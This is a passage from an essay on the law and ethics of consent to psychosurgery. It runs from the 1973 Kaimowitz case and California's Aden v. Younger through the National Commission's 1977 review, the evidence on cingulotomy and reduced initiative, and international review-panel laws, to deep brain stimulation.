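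His parents signed as well, but later testified that they had agreed only to the electrodes and not to the destruction of any tissue.

Rodin set up two committees of three people each. One reviewed the science. The other reviewed Doe's consent, and its members were a Catholic monsignor, an accountant and Ralph Slovenko, a professor of law and psychiatry. Both committees approved. This was nominally much more scrutiny than any lobotomy patient had received, but Rodin had created both committees and his project depended on their approval.

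On January 12, 1973, a few days before surgeons were due to insert the electrodes, Slovenko asked Doe whether he would seek the surgery if he were free. Doe said yes, if tests showed it would help. He did not think surgery would get him out by itself, but he called it "a step in obtaining my release". Doe had also appeared at Slovenko's university seminar, where participants disagreed about his motives, though all their explanations could have been true. Some thought he wanted to get out, others that he wanted to atone for his crime, and others that he trusted the doctors because nobody else had taken an interest in him in nearly 18 years.

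Gabe Kaimowitz, a legal services lawyer, heard about the plan that month. He took the story to the *Detroit Free Press* and then sued on Doe's behalf, without first meeting him or asking what he wanted. Doe went on local television and repeated that he wanted the operation. The state withdrew its approval in March because of the bad publicity. Later that month the court ruled that Doe's detention was unconstitutional, and after hearing testimony it ordered his release.

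Doe then withdrew his consent. He said that nobody had pressured him, but that he had agreed in order to seem cooperative and improve his chances of release. He had also been reading about psychosurgery since the case began and now understood the risks better. The Wayne County Circuit Court presented his change of mind as evidence of how confinement affects consent. It is good evidence that the consent he signed in October was flawed, but Doe had gained freedom and information at about the same time, so nobody can say which changed his mind. Two committees had reviewed his case without catching either his hope of winning release or his poor understanding of the risks.

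### What the Michigan judges decided

The state argued that nothing was left to decide because the project had ended and Doe was free. The three judges disagreed because officials could revive the experiment. On July 10, 1973, they ruled that an involuntarily detained mental patient cannot give valid consent to experimental psychosurgery.

The judges discussed capacity first. The study required an IQ of at least 80, and the judges accepted that a detained patient might be intelligent enough to understand the proposal. But they held that institutional life reduces capacity, because the staff make most of the patient's decisions and the patient loses a sense of his own worth. Doe had testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask for his preference. A comment in the N.Y.U. Review of Law and Social Change, *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health*, points out that the judges had defined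 capacity as the ability to understand the procedure and its risks, and that nobody had shown that Doe lacked it. This criticism seems right, and the harm the judges described belongs mostly under voluntariness. Still, a man may be out of practice at weighing decisions after making almost none for 17 years.

The judges found the effects of the surgery so uncertain that knowledgeable consent was "literally impossible". Witnesses agreed that doctors understood little about how this part of the brain affects behavior. No surgeon had ever used depth electrodes on someone like Doe, who had neither epilepsy nor another major neurological disorder. But this reasoning would also rule out consent by free patients, and the ruling covered only detained ones. According to the N.Y.U. comment, Doe's lawyers made a more careful argument that the doubts add up, so an operation at the limit of what the law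 permits should not be performed on a patient whose freedom to refuse is also in doubt.

Voluntariness was the court's strongest ground. The hospital controlled whether Doe could have a lamp in his room or go on a picnic with his family, and it might well control whether he ever left. The psychiatrist Andrew Watson testified that patients at Ionia would try almost anything to improve their lot. He preferred the word "pressure" to "coercion" because coercion implies a deliberate act. The people around Doe may have been sincere, but a doctor who controls a patient's release can put heavy pressure on him merely by asking.

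The defense replied that patients at Ionia were evidently able to say no, because 13 others there had written a letter refusing to take part. The judges called the letter irrelevant, but it deserved a better answer. It shows that some men at Ionia could refuse, at least as a group and after the case was in the newspapers. Still, a man who agrees may be doing so to please his doctors, and other patients' refusals are no evidence against that.

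The judges ruled in a couple of sentences that Doe's parents could not consent for him either, although relatives had consented to most lobotomies. They reasoned that a guardian cannot agree to something the patient would be legally unable to agree to alone. The N.Y.U. comment gives a better reason: if guardians could consent where competent patients could not, researchers could use the most helpless patients for experiments that the law forbade on everyone else.

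The judges also reasoned that the First Amendment's protection for expressing ideas is worthless unless it covers the ability to generate them. Experimental psychosurgery can blunt emotion, deaden memory and limit new ideas, so the state could not perform it on a detained patient, even one who agreed, without a compelling reason. Michigan had shown none. The judges found a similar protection in the right to privacy, which they thought should cover a person's mind at least as well as the marital bedroom.

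Commentators liked this part of the opinion least. *The Devil's Advocate*, a short column in a psychiatry and law bulletin, asks where a right to generate ideas would end, since medication, psychotherapy, schools and advertising all intrude on mental processes. The philosopher Robert Neville thought psychoanalysis changed people more profoundly than psychosurgery did. Others asked why Doe could not waive a right that was supposed to protect him. The judges' best reply is that the First Amendment restrains governments, and here the government held Doe, paid for the study and ran the clinic. That reply has some force, but it limits the argument to state power, so the argument would not apply to a private surgeon, let alone an advertiser.

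The ruling was narrow. It covered only experimental brain surgery on involuntarily detained adults, and the judges tied it to the medical knowledge of 1973. Detained patients could still consent to accepted brain operations, such as the removal of a tumor. The judges thought these patients might also be able to consent to surgery on the amygdala, with suitable review, if it became accepted. The ruling came from a trial court, so judges elsewhere did not have to follow its reasoning.

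### Patients who wanted the treatment

California's legislature tried regulation instead of a ban. Its 1974 law gave mental patients the right to refuse psychosurgery and put several conditions on those who wanted it:

- The patient had to have capacity and give written, informed consent.
- The doctor had to explain the operation to a "responsible relative" or guardian as well.
- Three appointed physicians had to examine the patient and agree unanimously that she had capacity, that other treatments had failed and that she "critically needed" surgery.
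- At least 72 hours had to pass between the patient's written consent and the operation.

Similar rules applied to electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a seizure. Two patients and their doctors sued. One patient wanted psychosurgery, and the other had received ECT and thought she might need it again. Their complaint was the opposite of the one Kaimowitz had made for Doe, since the state was obstructing treatment the patients had chosen.

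In *Aden v. Younger* (1976), the California Court of Appeal took seriously the obstacles the state had put in the way of people who needed and wanted treatment, even though the state was not trying to control what patients thought. The judges wrote that these patients' freedom of thought "remains impaired because they cannot get treatment". They also worried that patients would avoid treatment if they had to reveal their illness to officials. They therefore required the state to show a compelling interest in each restriction and to use the least drastic means of serving it.

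An operation can damage a person's ability to think and choose, but so can severe depression, and a rule that blocks the operation leaves the patient with the depression. This valuable correction to the Michigan opinion means that freedom of thought does not by itself settle whether a patient should have surgery.

The judges did not object to a panel checking whether a patient had capacity and was choosing freely. For detained patients, they let the panel also review the treatment decision itself, because nobody could fully confirm that such a patient's consent was voluntary. It was harder to justify letting three strangers decide whether a competent volunteer could have a treatment once the panel had confirmed that she understood it and wanted it.

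For psychosurgery, the judges thought there was a good enough reason because the operation was experimental and irreversible, and some of its risks were unknown. Money from a lawsuit could not repair the damage. A surgeon might also not be the most objective judge of his own patient's consent, or of whether an experimental operation suited her. The judges saw ECT differently because it was an established treatment with less serious hazards. The panel could therefore check an ECT patient's consent, but it could not overrule a competent volunteer and her doctor on whether she should have the treatment.

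The judges acknowledged that both treatments act on the mind. They noted that nobody disputed that ECT causes memory loss, but that doctors disagreed about how much of it is permanent. The judges distinguished the treatments by how dangerous they were and how well doctors understood their results, so new evidence could change that distinction.

The judges struck down the duty to inform a relative, which exposed the nature and seriousness of the patient's illness. They could see no purpose in it, since the law gave the relative no standing to assert the patient's rights. Relatives had routinely authorized lobotomies twenty-five years earlier, but a patient could now choose psychosurgery without her doctor having to tell her family.

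The judges also found "critically needed" too vague and the law's provision for hearings inadequate. They declined to rewrite the statute and threw out all the treatment rules, including the psychosurgery review that they had approved in principle. The legislature passed a replacement the same year. It kept the 72-hour wait and the three physicians, who had to find that the operation was "definitely indicated" and the least drastic alternative available. Patients without capacity could not have psychosurgery, even if a guardian consented, and neither could anyone under 18. A separate 1974 law required a judge's approval for people confined through the criminal courts. California thus rejected the Michigan view that confinement alone makes consent impossible.

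### The commission's evidence

In 1973 Senator J. Glenn Beall proposed a two-year moratorium on psychosurgery in federally funded facilities. Congress dropped the idea because it had too little information, and told the new National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research to collect some. Its 11 members reported in March 1977. They counted implanted electrodes as psychosurgery if their main purpose was to change behavior or emotion.

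The psychologist Elliot Valenstein surveyed psychosurgery for the Commission and estimated that American surgeons performed about 400 operations a year in the early 1970s. Most patients were middle-class, and 56 percent were women. Of 600 patients treated by some of the most active surgeons, one was Black, two were Asian American and six were Hispanic. He found only seven operations on children since 1970, and no reports of operations on prisoners beyond the three in California. The surgeons themselves supplied the racial figures, but the figures make it hard to believe that psychosurgery was already a common tool of racial control.

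Valenstein graded published studies from 1, for the best design, to 6, for description without a comparison group. Nearly 90 percent of the American articles scored 4 or worse. The Commission also paid for two evaluations of patients by teams that had not treated them.

Allan Mirsky and Maressa Orzack of Boston University compared 27 patients who had undergone one of several kinds of operation with eight similar patients who had not. Fourteen of the 27 had very favorable results and said they would have the surgery again in similar circumstances. Counting moderate improvement, the success rate was 78 percent, or 21 patients. In tests two to nine years after surgery, the patients did about as well as the comparison group on most tasks but had more trouble switching from one sorting rule to another.

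At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Hans-Lukas Teuber, Suzanne Corkin and Thomas Twitchell were already studying one surgeon's patients, and the Commission paid them to speed up and expand the work. All 34 patients had undergone cingulotomy, in which the surgeon destroys a small area in a band of brain tissue called the cingulate. The team saw 18 of them both before and after surgery, making this the better-designed study. Nine of the 11 patients with persistent pain had complete or nearly complete relief, and five of the seven with depression had at least partial relief. Results for the other 16 were mixed. The team found no losses from surgery except a drop in performance on a maze that patients learned by touch, which generally faded.

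These results were far better than critics of psychosurgery had predicted, although the samples were small. The tests covered intelligence, memory, attention, fluency and movement, but none of those described in the Commission's report measured what patients cared about or their drive, the loss of which was the best-known harm of lobotomy. A patient can do well on a memory test without wanting much. Psychiatric examinations, interviews with relatives and employment figures may have picked up some of these changes (18 of Teuber's patients had jobs after surgery, compared with 15 before). Patients' willingness to have the surgery again doesn't show whether their drive or concerns had changed, for the same reason that the letters to Freeman didn't. Teuber also noted how devoted the patients and surgeons were to each other, which may have contributed to the good results.

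The findings raised doubts about the distinction in *Aden*. Teuber's patients who had received ECT did worse on many tests than those who had not, and those who had received more than 50 treatments had severe memory problems. Teuber warned that they were also older and sicker, so ECT may not have been the cause. Even so, one of the teams suggested that psychosurgery might be less risky than years of continued ECT, a treatment the California judges had considered safe enough to leave to patients and their doctors.

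### Safeguards or exclusion

The Commission decided against a ban. Until researchers had shown that a procedure was safe and effective, it wanted a hospital review board to approve each operation after checking the surgeon's competence, the choice of patient, the plans for follow-up and the consent. It added further steps for people who were less able to protect themselves:

| Patient | Approval required |
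|---|---|
| Competent adult living outside an institution | Hospital review board and the patient's own consent |
| Competent adult living voluntarily in a mental institution | The same, plus a national board's finding that the procedure has demonstrable benefit for the patient's disorder |
| Prisoner, involuntarily committed patient, or adult who has a guardian or lacks capacity | Both boards and a court, with a lawyer for the patient; the patient's consent, or a guardian's if the patient lacks capacity and does not object |
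| Minor | Both boards and a court, with a lawyer for the child; consent from both parents or a guardian, and no objection from a mature minor |

Prisoners and committed patients would have surgery at a hospital separate from the institution confining them, and nobody could offer them parole or release for agreeing. No surgeon could operate on an adult who objected, even if a court had found the patient incompetent and a guardian had consented. This rule would have prohibited the lobotomy of Roman Tritz, whom orderlies held down for the operation after his parents agreed to it.

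The Commission accepted the Michigan court's point that institutions weaken people's ability to choose. But it thought it unfair to deny all confined patients a possible benefit without letting any of them show that they could still choose. Jesse Barber, a neurosurgeon at Howard University, had made a related argument at a conference on minorities and human experimentation. He believed that opposition to psychosurgery was keeping Black patients from operations that could help them. Most of his audience was evidently more worried about abuse, and the conference recommended against psychosurgery on prisoners and involuntarily confined people.

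The fairness argument is persuasive for a severely depressed woman on a locked ward, if the operation has already helped similar patients outside. It is much weaker for Doe. Under the Commission's rules, the national board would normally have wanted evidence from patients who were not confined, and there was none for men like him. His operation would probably still have failed the test, but on the ground that nobody knew whether it worked. This seems a better reason than his confinement, since it would protect a free man too.

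Patricia King, a law professor on the Commission, dissented on one point. She wanted court review for voluntary patients in institutions as well, because the Commission had no data showing that they differed from committed patients in any way that mattered. Someone might, for example, agree to enter a hospital in exchange for reduced criminal charges. The California judges had similarly observed that a "voluntary" patient was often just one who had not formally protested.

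The lawyer George Annas attacked the whole report in *The Attempted Revival of Psychosurgery*. He objected mainly to its definition of psychosurgery, which included operations that relieve the emotional response to pain without removing the sensation. Annas considered surgery for pain generally uncontroversial. Fifteen of the 61 patients in the two studies were pain patients, and surgery succeeded for 11 of them. He calculated that without the pain patients, the success rate fell from a majority to about 43 percent. He added that 20 of the remaining 46 patients had needed more than one operation. Counting each earlier operation as a failure brought the rate below 30 percent, lower than a published estimate of how often surgery succeeds as a placebo.

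Annas was right that the Commission should have kept the pain patients separate when it judged how well surgery worked for mental illness. His second calculation is less certain, because the Commission reported 20 repeat patients among all 61, and his figure holds only if none of the 20 were pain patients. But there was a reason to include pain operations in the definition of psychosurgery. A patient who still feels pain but no longer minds it has undergone the kind of change that makes psychosurgery hard to consent to, even if almost everybody would welcome it.

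Annas's other objections hold up better. Four of the roughly 140 surgeons who performed psychosurgery had volunteered the 61 patients' cases, and surgeons have little reason to volunteer their failures. Neither study included involuntarily committed patients or amygdala surgery for violence, so the results could not show that the Michigan judges had been wrong about Doe. Annas also objected to letting parents consent for children when the Commission had found no evidence that psychosurgery had ever helped a child.

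Annas also raised a problem that applies to the courts as much as to the Commission. The strictest safeguards in all three cases depended heavily on psychosurgery being experimental, so they would weaken once researchers proved an operation safe and effective. But Annas argued that psychosurgery is more dangerous to society if it works, because officials could then reliably change prisoners, dissidents and other people they found troublesome. Proof that an operation reliably makes people calmer would settle the medical question, but not who should be allowed to decide that someone ought to be calmer.

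The recommendations were not binding. The law gave the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, Joseph Califano, until November 21, 1977, to respond to them. He published his answer almost a year late, in the department's *Determination of the Secretary Regarding the Recommendation on Psychosurgery* (1978), where he first offered to help leading professional bodies. The federal government later added separate parts for prisoners and for children to its rules on human research, but never one for psychosurgery.

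## Cingulotomy and independent approval, 1962 to the present

Cingulotomy, the operation that Teuber's team studied for the National Commission, outlasted the controversy over psychosurgery and is still in use. It is far more precise than lobotomy, and the laws that govern it usually require the patient's own consent. But researchers have found that patients start fewer activities on their own afterwards, so cingulotomy raises a milder form of the question about consent that lobotomy raised.

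Cingulotomy targets the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies on the inner side of each frontal lobe and curves around the front of the corpus callosum, the band of fibers joining the two halves of the brain. Psychiatric interest in the operation grew partly out of its use for pain. *Magnetic Resonance-Guided Focused Ultrasound Surgery for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorders* (Chang, Jung and Chang, 2021) describes a 1962 report by Foltz and White that their pain patients also became less anxious or depressed. By 1967 Ballantine and colleagues had operated on 57 people with mental disorders, 30 of whom improved to some degree.

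The surgeon guides a thin probe to the target on each side and heats the tip, which permanently destroys a spot about 5 millimeters across. Unlike the early lobotomists, the surgeon can check on a scan afterwards where the damage is. *From lobotomy to connectomics* (González, Rumià and colleagues, 2026) reports that cingulotomy was one of the two most common psychiatric operations by the 1970s.

Nobody is sure why cingulotomy helps. Lauro, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit-based neuromodulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, review recordings from patients who were awake during surgery. Cells in the cingulate changed their firing when a task contained a conflict, such as naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color. Their firing also seemed to predict how demanding the task was about to be, which helped patients adjust their speed. After surgery, patients lost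 this ability. One hypothesis is that obsessions depend on false alarms from this system. On this view, a man who has locked his door keeps feeling that something is wrong, and the operation stops the feeling. But that feeling is often useful, and *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network* lists changes in how patients judge errors and respond to other people's pain among the possible risks.

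### Results for obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive, distressing thoughts and feel driven to repeat rituals. Surgeons offer cingulotomy to those whom drugs and therapy have not helped. An early series by Ballantine's group included 32 such patients, operated on between 1962 and 1982. Lauro and colleagues report that 56 percent became functionally well or improved, though outcomes were rated only on a subjective scale from 0 to 5.

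Doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital later used a standard measure, the Yale-Brown Obsessive Compulsive Scale, which runs from 0 to 40. Sheth and colleagues reported in 2013 on 64 patients who had surgery between 1989 and 2009. After an average of 64 months, 47 percent had a full response, meaning their scores had fallen by at least 35 percent. Another 22 percent had a partial response, a fall of 25 to 34 percent.

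A patient can have a full response and still have plenty of symptoms. In a Korean series of 17 patients that Chang and colleagues describe, the average score before surgery was 35. A patient who started there and just met the threshold for a full response would finish at about 23. The Korean patients did better than that on average, with scores falling by 48 percent over at least two years.

None of these studies compared patients with people who had a sham operation. Being chosen for brain surgery and followed closely afterwards can by itself raise hopes and lower symptom scores. In one trial of deep brain stimulation for OCD, 38 percent of patients improved by more than 25 percent during sham treatment. But the Boston patients had stayed ill through the standard treatments, and a placebo effect lasting five years would be surprising.

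Only one randomized trial has compared a destructive operation for OCD with a sham procedure. The operation was capsulotomy, which destroys part of a fiber tract connecting the front of the brain with deeper structures. Doctors made the lesions with focused gamma radiation, which needs no incision, so they could convincingly pretend to treat eight of the 16 patients. After a year, symptom scores had fallen significantly more in the treated group, but Chang and colleagues note that the difference in the number of responders, the trial's main measure, was not statistically significant. With eight patients in each group, only a very large difference would have reached significance.

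Reviewers in 2026 still read this evidence differently. Lauro and colleagues call cingulotomy and capsulotomy clinically effective. *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network* stresses that most of the data come from small observational groups treated in different ways and are not good enough to predict whether a particular patient will benefit. The cautious reading is more useful for consent, because a patient deciding on surgery wants to know what will happen to her. She should also hear about complications. Chang and colleagues cite rates of 14 percent for mild or temporary ones, such as urinary problems, and about 5 percent for serious or permanent ones, such as epilepsy.

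### Patients who started fewer things

The tests described in the National Commission's report had not covered drive. In *Alteration of Intention and Self-Initiated Action Associated With Bilateral Anterior Cingulotomy*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (1999) tested for an effect on it. They compared 18 people who had undergone cingulotomy for chronic pain at least a year earlier with 20 pain patients who had not had surgery.

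Most psychological tests tell a person what to do and when to begin, which can hide trouble starting without a prompt. So the team added some tasks with very little prompting. During 30 minutes of a clinical interview, an examiner counted how often the patient said something other than an answer to a question. Patients also had five minutes to draw as many different doodles as they could on a blank sheet of paper, and then were asked to make as many different objects as they could from a 100-piece Tinker Toy set.

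The surgical patients produced less on all three tasks, although their IQ, memory and language were no worse than the comparison group's. The number of spontaneous remarks, combined with one attention test, sorted 92 percent of the participants into the correct group (84 percent under a stricter check).

The surgical patients do not seem to have been unusually passive before surgery. The same researchers tested 12 of them before surgery and again 3 and 12 months later, for *Impairments of attention after cingulotomy* (1999). These 12 scored about as well as the comparison group before surgery, and their spontaneous output fell afterwards. However, the examiners knew who had undergone surgery, and deciding whether a remark is spontaneous takes some judgment. People in less pain may also have less to volunteer in a medical interview, but this would not explain why the patients drew fewer doodles.

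Although the patients initiated less during testing, two-thirds reported an overall benefit from the operation, and the share taking opiates fell from nearly all to 44 percent. Their pain rating fell only from 8.6 to 6.8 on a 10-point scale, but their rating of how much pain interfered with their lives fell from 9.5 to 4.3.

The relief and the loss may have a common cause. Cohen, in *Emotional and Personality Changes Following Cingulotomy*, found that patients became less tense and less angry, and that their tension scores correlated with their performance on tests of attention and initiative. If the damage that eases tension also weakens the urge to begin things, more accurate surgery will not produce one effect without the other. A correlation in such a small group is only weak evidence of a common cause.

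These tasks measured whether patients started an activity and kept at it, rather than how much they wanted to do it. A patient who draws fewer doodles may like drawing as much as ever. But drive is part of motivation, and a woman who still loves her garden but no longer gets around to tending it has lost something she would probably have wanted to be warned about. Cohen and colleagues advised warning patients that they should expect less spontaneity and persistence, and that this might feel like a change in personality. John Doe's consent form in Detroit did not include this warning.

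Lauro and colleagues treat reduced spontaneity as a drawback of cingulotomy for OCD as well. They may be right, but Cohen's patients had pain, and no history of psychiatric illness before the pain began. A patient with OCD who no longer spends hours washing her hands might start far more activities than before, even if her urge to start them is weaker.

### Consent plus a panel

A patient can weigh a warning like this only if she has capacity and is free from pressure. Since the 1970s many legislatures have required someone other than her surgeon to check both. Under the usual rule, the operation can go ahead only if the patient consents and an independent person or panel approves. *International Legal Approaches to Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (Chandler, Cabrera and colleagues, 2021) compares laws of this kind around the world. The table shows how six jurisdictions treat destructive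 brain surgery for mental illness.

| Jurisdiction | Banned? | Whose consent | Who else must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | No | The patient's | An appointed doctor and two appointed people who are not doctors |
| Scotland | No | The patient's; a patient without capacity must not object | An independent doctor and two appointed people who are not doctors; also the Court of Session if the patient lacks capacity |
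| Western Australia | Only under age 16 | The patient's, which an adult may give in an advance directive | Mental Health Tribunal |
| New South Wales | Yes | No consent makes it lawful | Nobody can approve it |
| India | No | The patient's | Mental Health Review Board |
| California | Only for minors | The patient's | Three physicians, who must agree unanimously with the patient's own doctor |

In England and Wales, the two lay appointees certify only that the patient has capacity and has consented. The appointed doctor certifies the same and, after consulting a nurse and another professional who have worked with the patient, that the treatment is appropriate. The *Mental Health Act 1983* also applies these rules to patients who are not detained, so any adult who wants a cingulotomy for depression needs this certification as well as a willing surgeon.

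This kind of review could have helped some of Freeman's patients. An outsider who asked Gretchen Reb why she had agreed might have learned that she was trying to save her marriage. Under Western Australia's law, the tribunal would also have had to be satisfied that she had tried every reasonable alternative likely to give lasting benefit, that the operation had clinical merit, and that the surgeon was qualified.

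Review works only if the reviewers are independent and ask good questions. Rodin chose both of the committees that approved surgery on John Doe, whereas in England a public regulator appoints the reviewers. California falls in between, because the hospital or clinic picks one of the three physicians and the local mental health director picks the other two. Western Australia has one of the most detailed lists of factors for a panel to consider, including the risks, the family's views and the consequences of not operating. The list does not specifically mention loss of drive or interest. A conscientious tribunal could ask about this under the heading of well-being, but another might approve a well-run operation without raising it.

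Some laws also require follow-up after surgery. In the Australian state of Victoria, a psychiatrist involved in the patient's care must report the results to the state's Chief Psychiatrist within three months and again 9 to 12 months after surgery. This is much better than waiting for grateful letters, although the psychiatrist may be inclined to see success.

Britain's *Mental Health Act 2025*, which received royal assent on December 18, 2025, keeps the rule that the patient and the three appointees must all agree. It also requires the clinician in charge to evaluate alternatives, help the patient take part in the decision and consider the patient's "past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values". The appointed doctor must certify that the clinician did so. The sections containing these duties did not take effect immediately or in February 2026, according to *Legislation. Mental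 Health Act 2025*, a notice on a mental health law forum.

The new duty gives the reviewing doctor specific patient values to compare the operation with. For example, if a patient has always valued being the one who organizes everyone's holidays, the clinician should have considered that before proposing an operation that may reduce initiative.

The same Act gives patients much less protection against drug treatment. Doctors may medicate a detained patient who has capacity and refuses, if a second doctor certifies that the treatment is appropriate and the patient has also refused every suitable alternative, or there is none. Destructive brain surgery still needs the patient's consent unless it is immediately necessary to save life. Western Australia has no such exception for psychosurgery, and it is hard to see why anyone would need one. The difference between drugs and surgery makes sense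 if the main worry is permanence, since a patient can usually come off a drug, but less sense if the worry is that others will change a person's moods and motives against her will, which drugs can also do.

### The people these laws leave out

New South Wales bans psychosurgery for everyone, and its definition includes deep brain stimulation for psychiatric purposes. The ban probably prevents some bad operations, but it also sends patients elsewhere. Victoria's Psychosurgery Review Board noted in its 2011–12 report that five applications since 2007 had concerned people from other states, and put this down to restrictions on brain stimulation in those states. Five is not many, but it excludes any patients with severe OCD who couldn't afford the journey or couldn't face it.

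Other laws exclude people who lack capacity, either explicitly, as in Ontario, or by accepting only the patient's own consent, as in India. Georgia does not let people give a surrogate the power to consent to psychosurgery. These rules would have stopped most lobotomies, but they also close off treatment for people who will never be able to consent. The National Commission proposed waiting until a procedure had shown a benefit before opening it to such patients. Chandler and colleagues point out that this cannot work for problems found mainly in people without capacity, such as severe aggression and self-injury in some people with intellectual disabilities, because there is no group of consenting patients to provide the evidence.

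This is a real gap, and surgeons in less restrictive countries are already exploring operations for such behavior. But caregivers also have the most to gain from a calmer patient in this situation. Norbert Wiener's 1948 remark about custodial care applies equally here.

Scotland tries to keep the operation available to adults who lack capacity. An independent doctor must certify that the patient does not object and that the operation is in her best interests. Two people who are not doctors must separately certify that she lacks capacity and does not object. The Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, must then be satisfied that she does not object and that the operation is in her best interests. Relatives do not consent on her behalf. South Australia is more permissive and lets its tribunal consent for her, while Brazil accepts a guardian's consent if the regional medical council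 approves.

Like the National Commission's proposal, the Scottish rule protects anyone who resists, but it offers much less to someone too depressed or withdrawn to do so. A woman who hasn't objected to a meal, a bath or a change of ward in two years will probably not object to surgery either, and her silence is weak evidence of what she wants. Her protection depends almost entirely on the judge's view of her best interests, which may be a good one but is still another person's view of how she ought to feel. Approving surgery this way is defensible for someone in obvious torment, but it would be hard to defend for someone who is mainly difficult to look after.

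### Defining the thing to be regulated

Legislators must define psychosurgery to restrict it, and most have defined it by technique. English law covers "any surgical operation for destroying brain tissue" or its functioning. That definition described the field well in 1983, but it does not clearly cover an electrode that stimulates tissue without destroying it. Chang and colleagues describe focused ultrasound as a way of burning small lesions through the intact skull while watching the temperature on a scanner, and it is unclear whether this counts as a surgical operation. Saskatchewan's definition of destructive surgery requires "direct access to the brain", which seems to exclude ultrasound. Ontario's definition includes indirect access and so covers it.

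Adding detail to rules creates new gaps. Scotland brought deep brain stimulation under its rules by describing a device with a control unit "inserted in the chest", but surgeons sometimes put the unit in the upper back, which that wording doesn't cover.

Many definitions also depend on the diagnosis. New South Wales exempts procedures that relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Drugs for Parkinson's can cause pathological gambling, and doctors have used brain stimulation partly to reduce the drugs and end the gambling. Chandler and colleagues ask whether that counts as surgery for a mental disorder. The treatment changes the desire to gamble however the law classifies it, but the law could ban the operation for a patient without Parkinson's who wanted the same relief.

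The exemptions for pain are harder to justify. Ontario, Alberta and Texas leave surgery for intractable physical pain out of their definitions, much as George Annas wanted the National Commission to do. Yet the best evidence that cingulotomy reduces initiative comes from Cohen's patients, who all had the operation for pain. Patients like them therefore do not get the extra protection.

Chandler and colleagues favor a statute that lists some treatments and lets officials add others by regulation, as Scotland's does. This is sensible because regulations are easier to change than statutes, but it helps only if officials keep the list up to date. England has the same power and has used it to add one treatment, hormone implants that reduce men's sex drive. The implants destroy no brain tissue. The regulation covers them because they change what a man wants, or at least how strongly he wants it,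 but its wording excludes a tablet with the same purpose.

A law could instead prohibit a purpose, whatever the technique, and Utah has an odd example. The current text, as given in Counsel Stack's legal database entry *Specified treatments prohibited* (2026), makes it a felony to treat anyone for the purpose of "changing his concept of, belief about, or faith in God". The section covers lobotomy, surgery, drugs, psychoanalysis and most mental health counseling. New technology would not easily make it obsolete, because the offense depends mainly on the purpose of the treatment.

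But purpose is hard to prove, and the offense does not cover side effects. A surgeon who left a devout man indifferent to prayer while treating his depression would not have committed it. The section also makes no exception for patients who ask for the change. Suppose a woman with OCD is tormented by the belief that God will damn her for a stray thought, and she asks a therapist to help her stop believing it. A therapist who aims only to relieve her distress is probably safe, but one who tries to soften her idea of God, which may be what she needs, could face a felony charge.

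Another part of the same section makes it a misdemeanor to give shock treatment, lobotomy or surgery without written consent from the person's next of kin or legal guardian. It does not mention the patient's own consent. Utah's legislature kept the requirement when it renumbered and amended the section in 2025. Half a century earlier, California's judges had struck down a rule that only required doctors to inform a relative.

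## Deep brain stimulation and control of the settings, 1999 to the present

A cingulotomy permanently destroys brain tissue. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) seems to avoid this problem because the surgeon implants electrodes instead, and a clinician can then turn the current up, down or off. González and colleagues trace the technique to 1987, when doctors first used it successfully against a Parkinson's tremor. Its psychiatric use began in 1999, when a Belgian group reported stimulating the brain of a patient with OCD.

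Patients with a stimulator can keep deciding whether to continue treatment, which is a large improvement on lobotomy, where patients could consent only once and were sometimes not asked at all. But someone has to choose the settings, and in some patients the current setting affects which one they want next.

### What a clinician can adjust

The surgeon drills small holes in the skull, places thin electrodes deep in the brain, and runs wires under the skin to a battery-powered stimulator in the chest. For Parkinson's disease the stimulator typically sends 130 pulses a second, each lasting 60 millionths of a second. Clinicians can change the rate, length and strength of the pulses, and which of the metal contacts along the electrode deliver them. Newer systems offer thousands of options, according to *Electrophysiological signatures predict the therapeutic window of deep brain stimulation electrode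 contacts*.

Clinicians get quick feedback when adjusting stimulation for Parkinson's. *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming* describes the usual procedure. The clinician tries each contact in turn, raises the current in small steps, and notes the weakest current that helps and the weakest that causes side effects. The gap between the two is the therapeutic window. Stiffness usually eases within seconds, which the clinician can check by bending the patient's wrist.

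Clinicians have no equally convenient guide when treating obsessions and depression. For OCD, they may look for a sudden smile or burst of mirth as they test the electrode contacts. But *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* reports that two-thirds of contacts have no notable effect of this kind, and that nobody knows whether a smile predicts recovery. The clinician therefore depends heavily on what the patient says about her mood, which the current may be changing.

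The treatments called DBS also vary widely. *Has Deep Brain Stimulation Shown Its Full Potential in Treatment-Resistant Depression?* found studies that used anything from 2.5 to 10 volts, with pulses lasting between 30 and 450 microseconds. Two people who agreed to "DBS for depression" may have received quite different treatments.

Nobody can fully explain to them why it works, either. An early idea was that the current silences nearby cells, much like a temporary lesion. But according to *Electrical Stimulation of Cells*, stimulation may inhibit the body of a nerve cell while activating the long fiber that carries its signals elsewhere. Even for Parkinson's, which has been treated this way for more than 25 years, *Clinical utility of evoked potentials for programming subthalamic deep brain stimulation* calls the exact mechanism "poorly understood".

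### What switching it off undoes

Official descriptions of deep brain stimulation tend to be reassuring. Malta's health ministry writes in *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024) that "the procedure can be reversed". This is true of many effects of the current, but not of every consequence of having the implant.

Some critics want psychiatric DBS to face the same legal safeguards as other psychosurgery, as it already does in some places. In *No going back?*, Pugh (2019) concedes to them that inserting an electrode can scar brain tissue and that two patients developed epilepsy after DBS for chronic pain. He also concedes that some patients who had stimulation for movement disorders for more than four and a half years kept part of the benefit after it stopped, possibly because their brains had reorganized, and that nobody has good long-term evidence.

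Reversibility may depend on where the electrodes are. *Exploratory study of the long-term footprint of deep brain stimulation* examined animals a month after stimulation had ended. Animals stimulated in the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in feeling full, had lower levels of molecules that help the brain adapt. Those with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, showed changes in brain metabolism whether or not they had received current, so the electrodes themselves were presumably responsible. A patient considering DBS for her mood can't assume that results from tremor patients apply to her.

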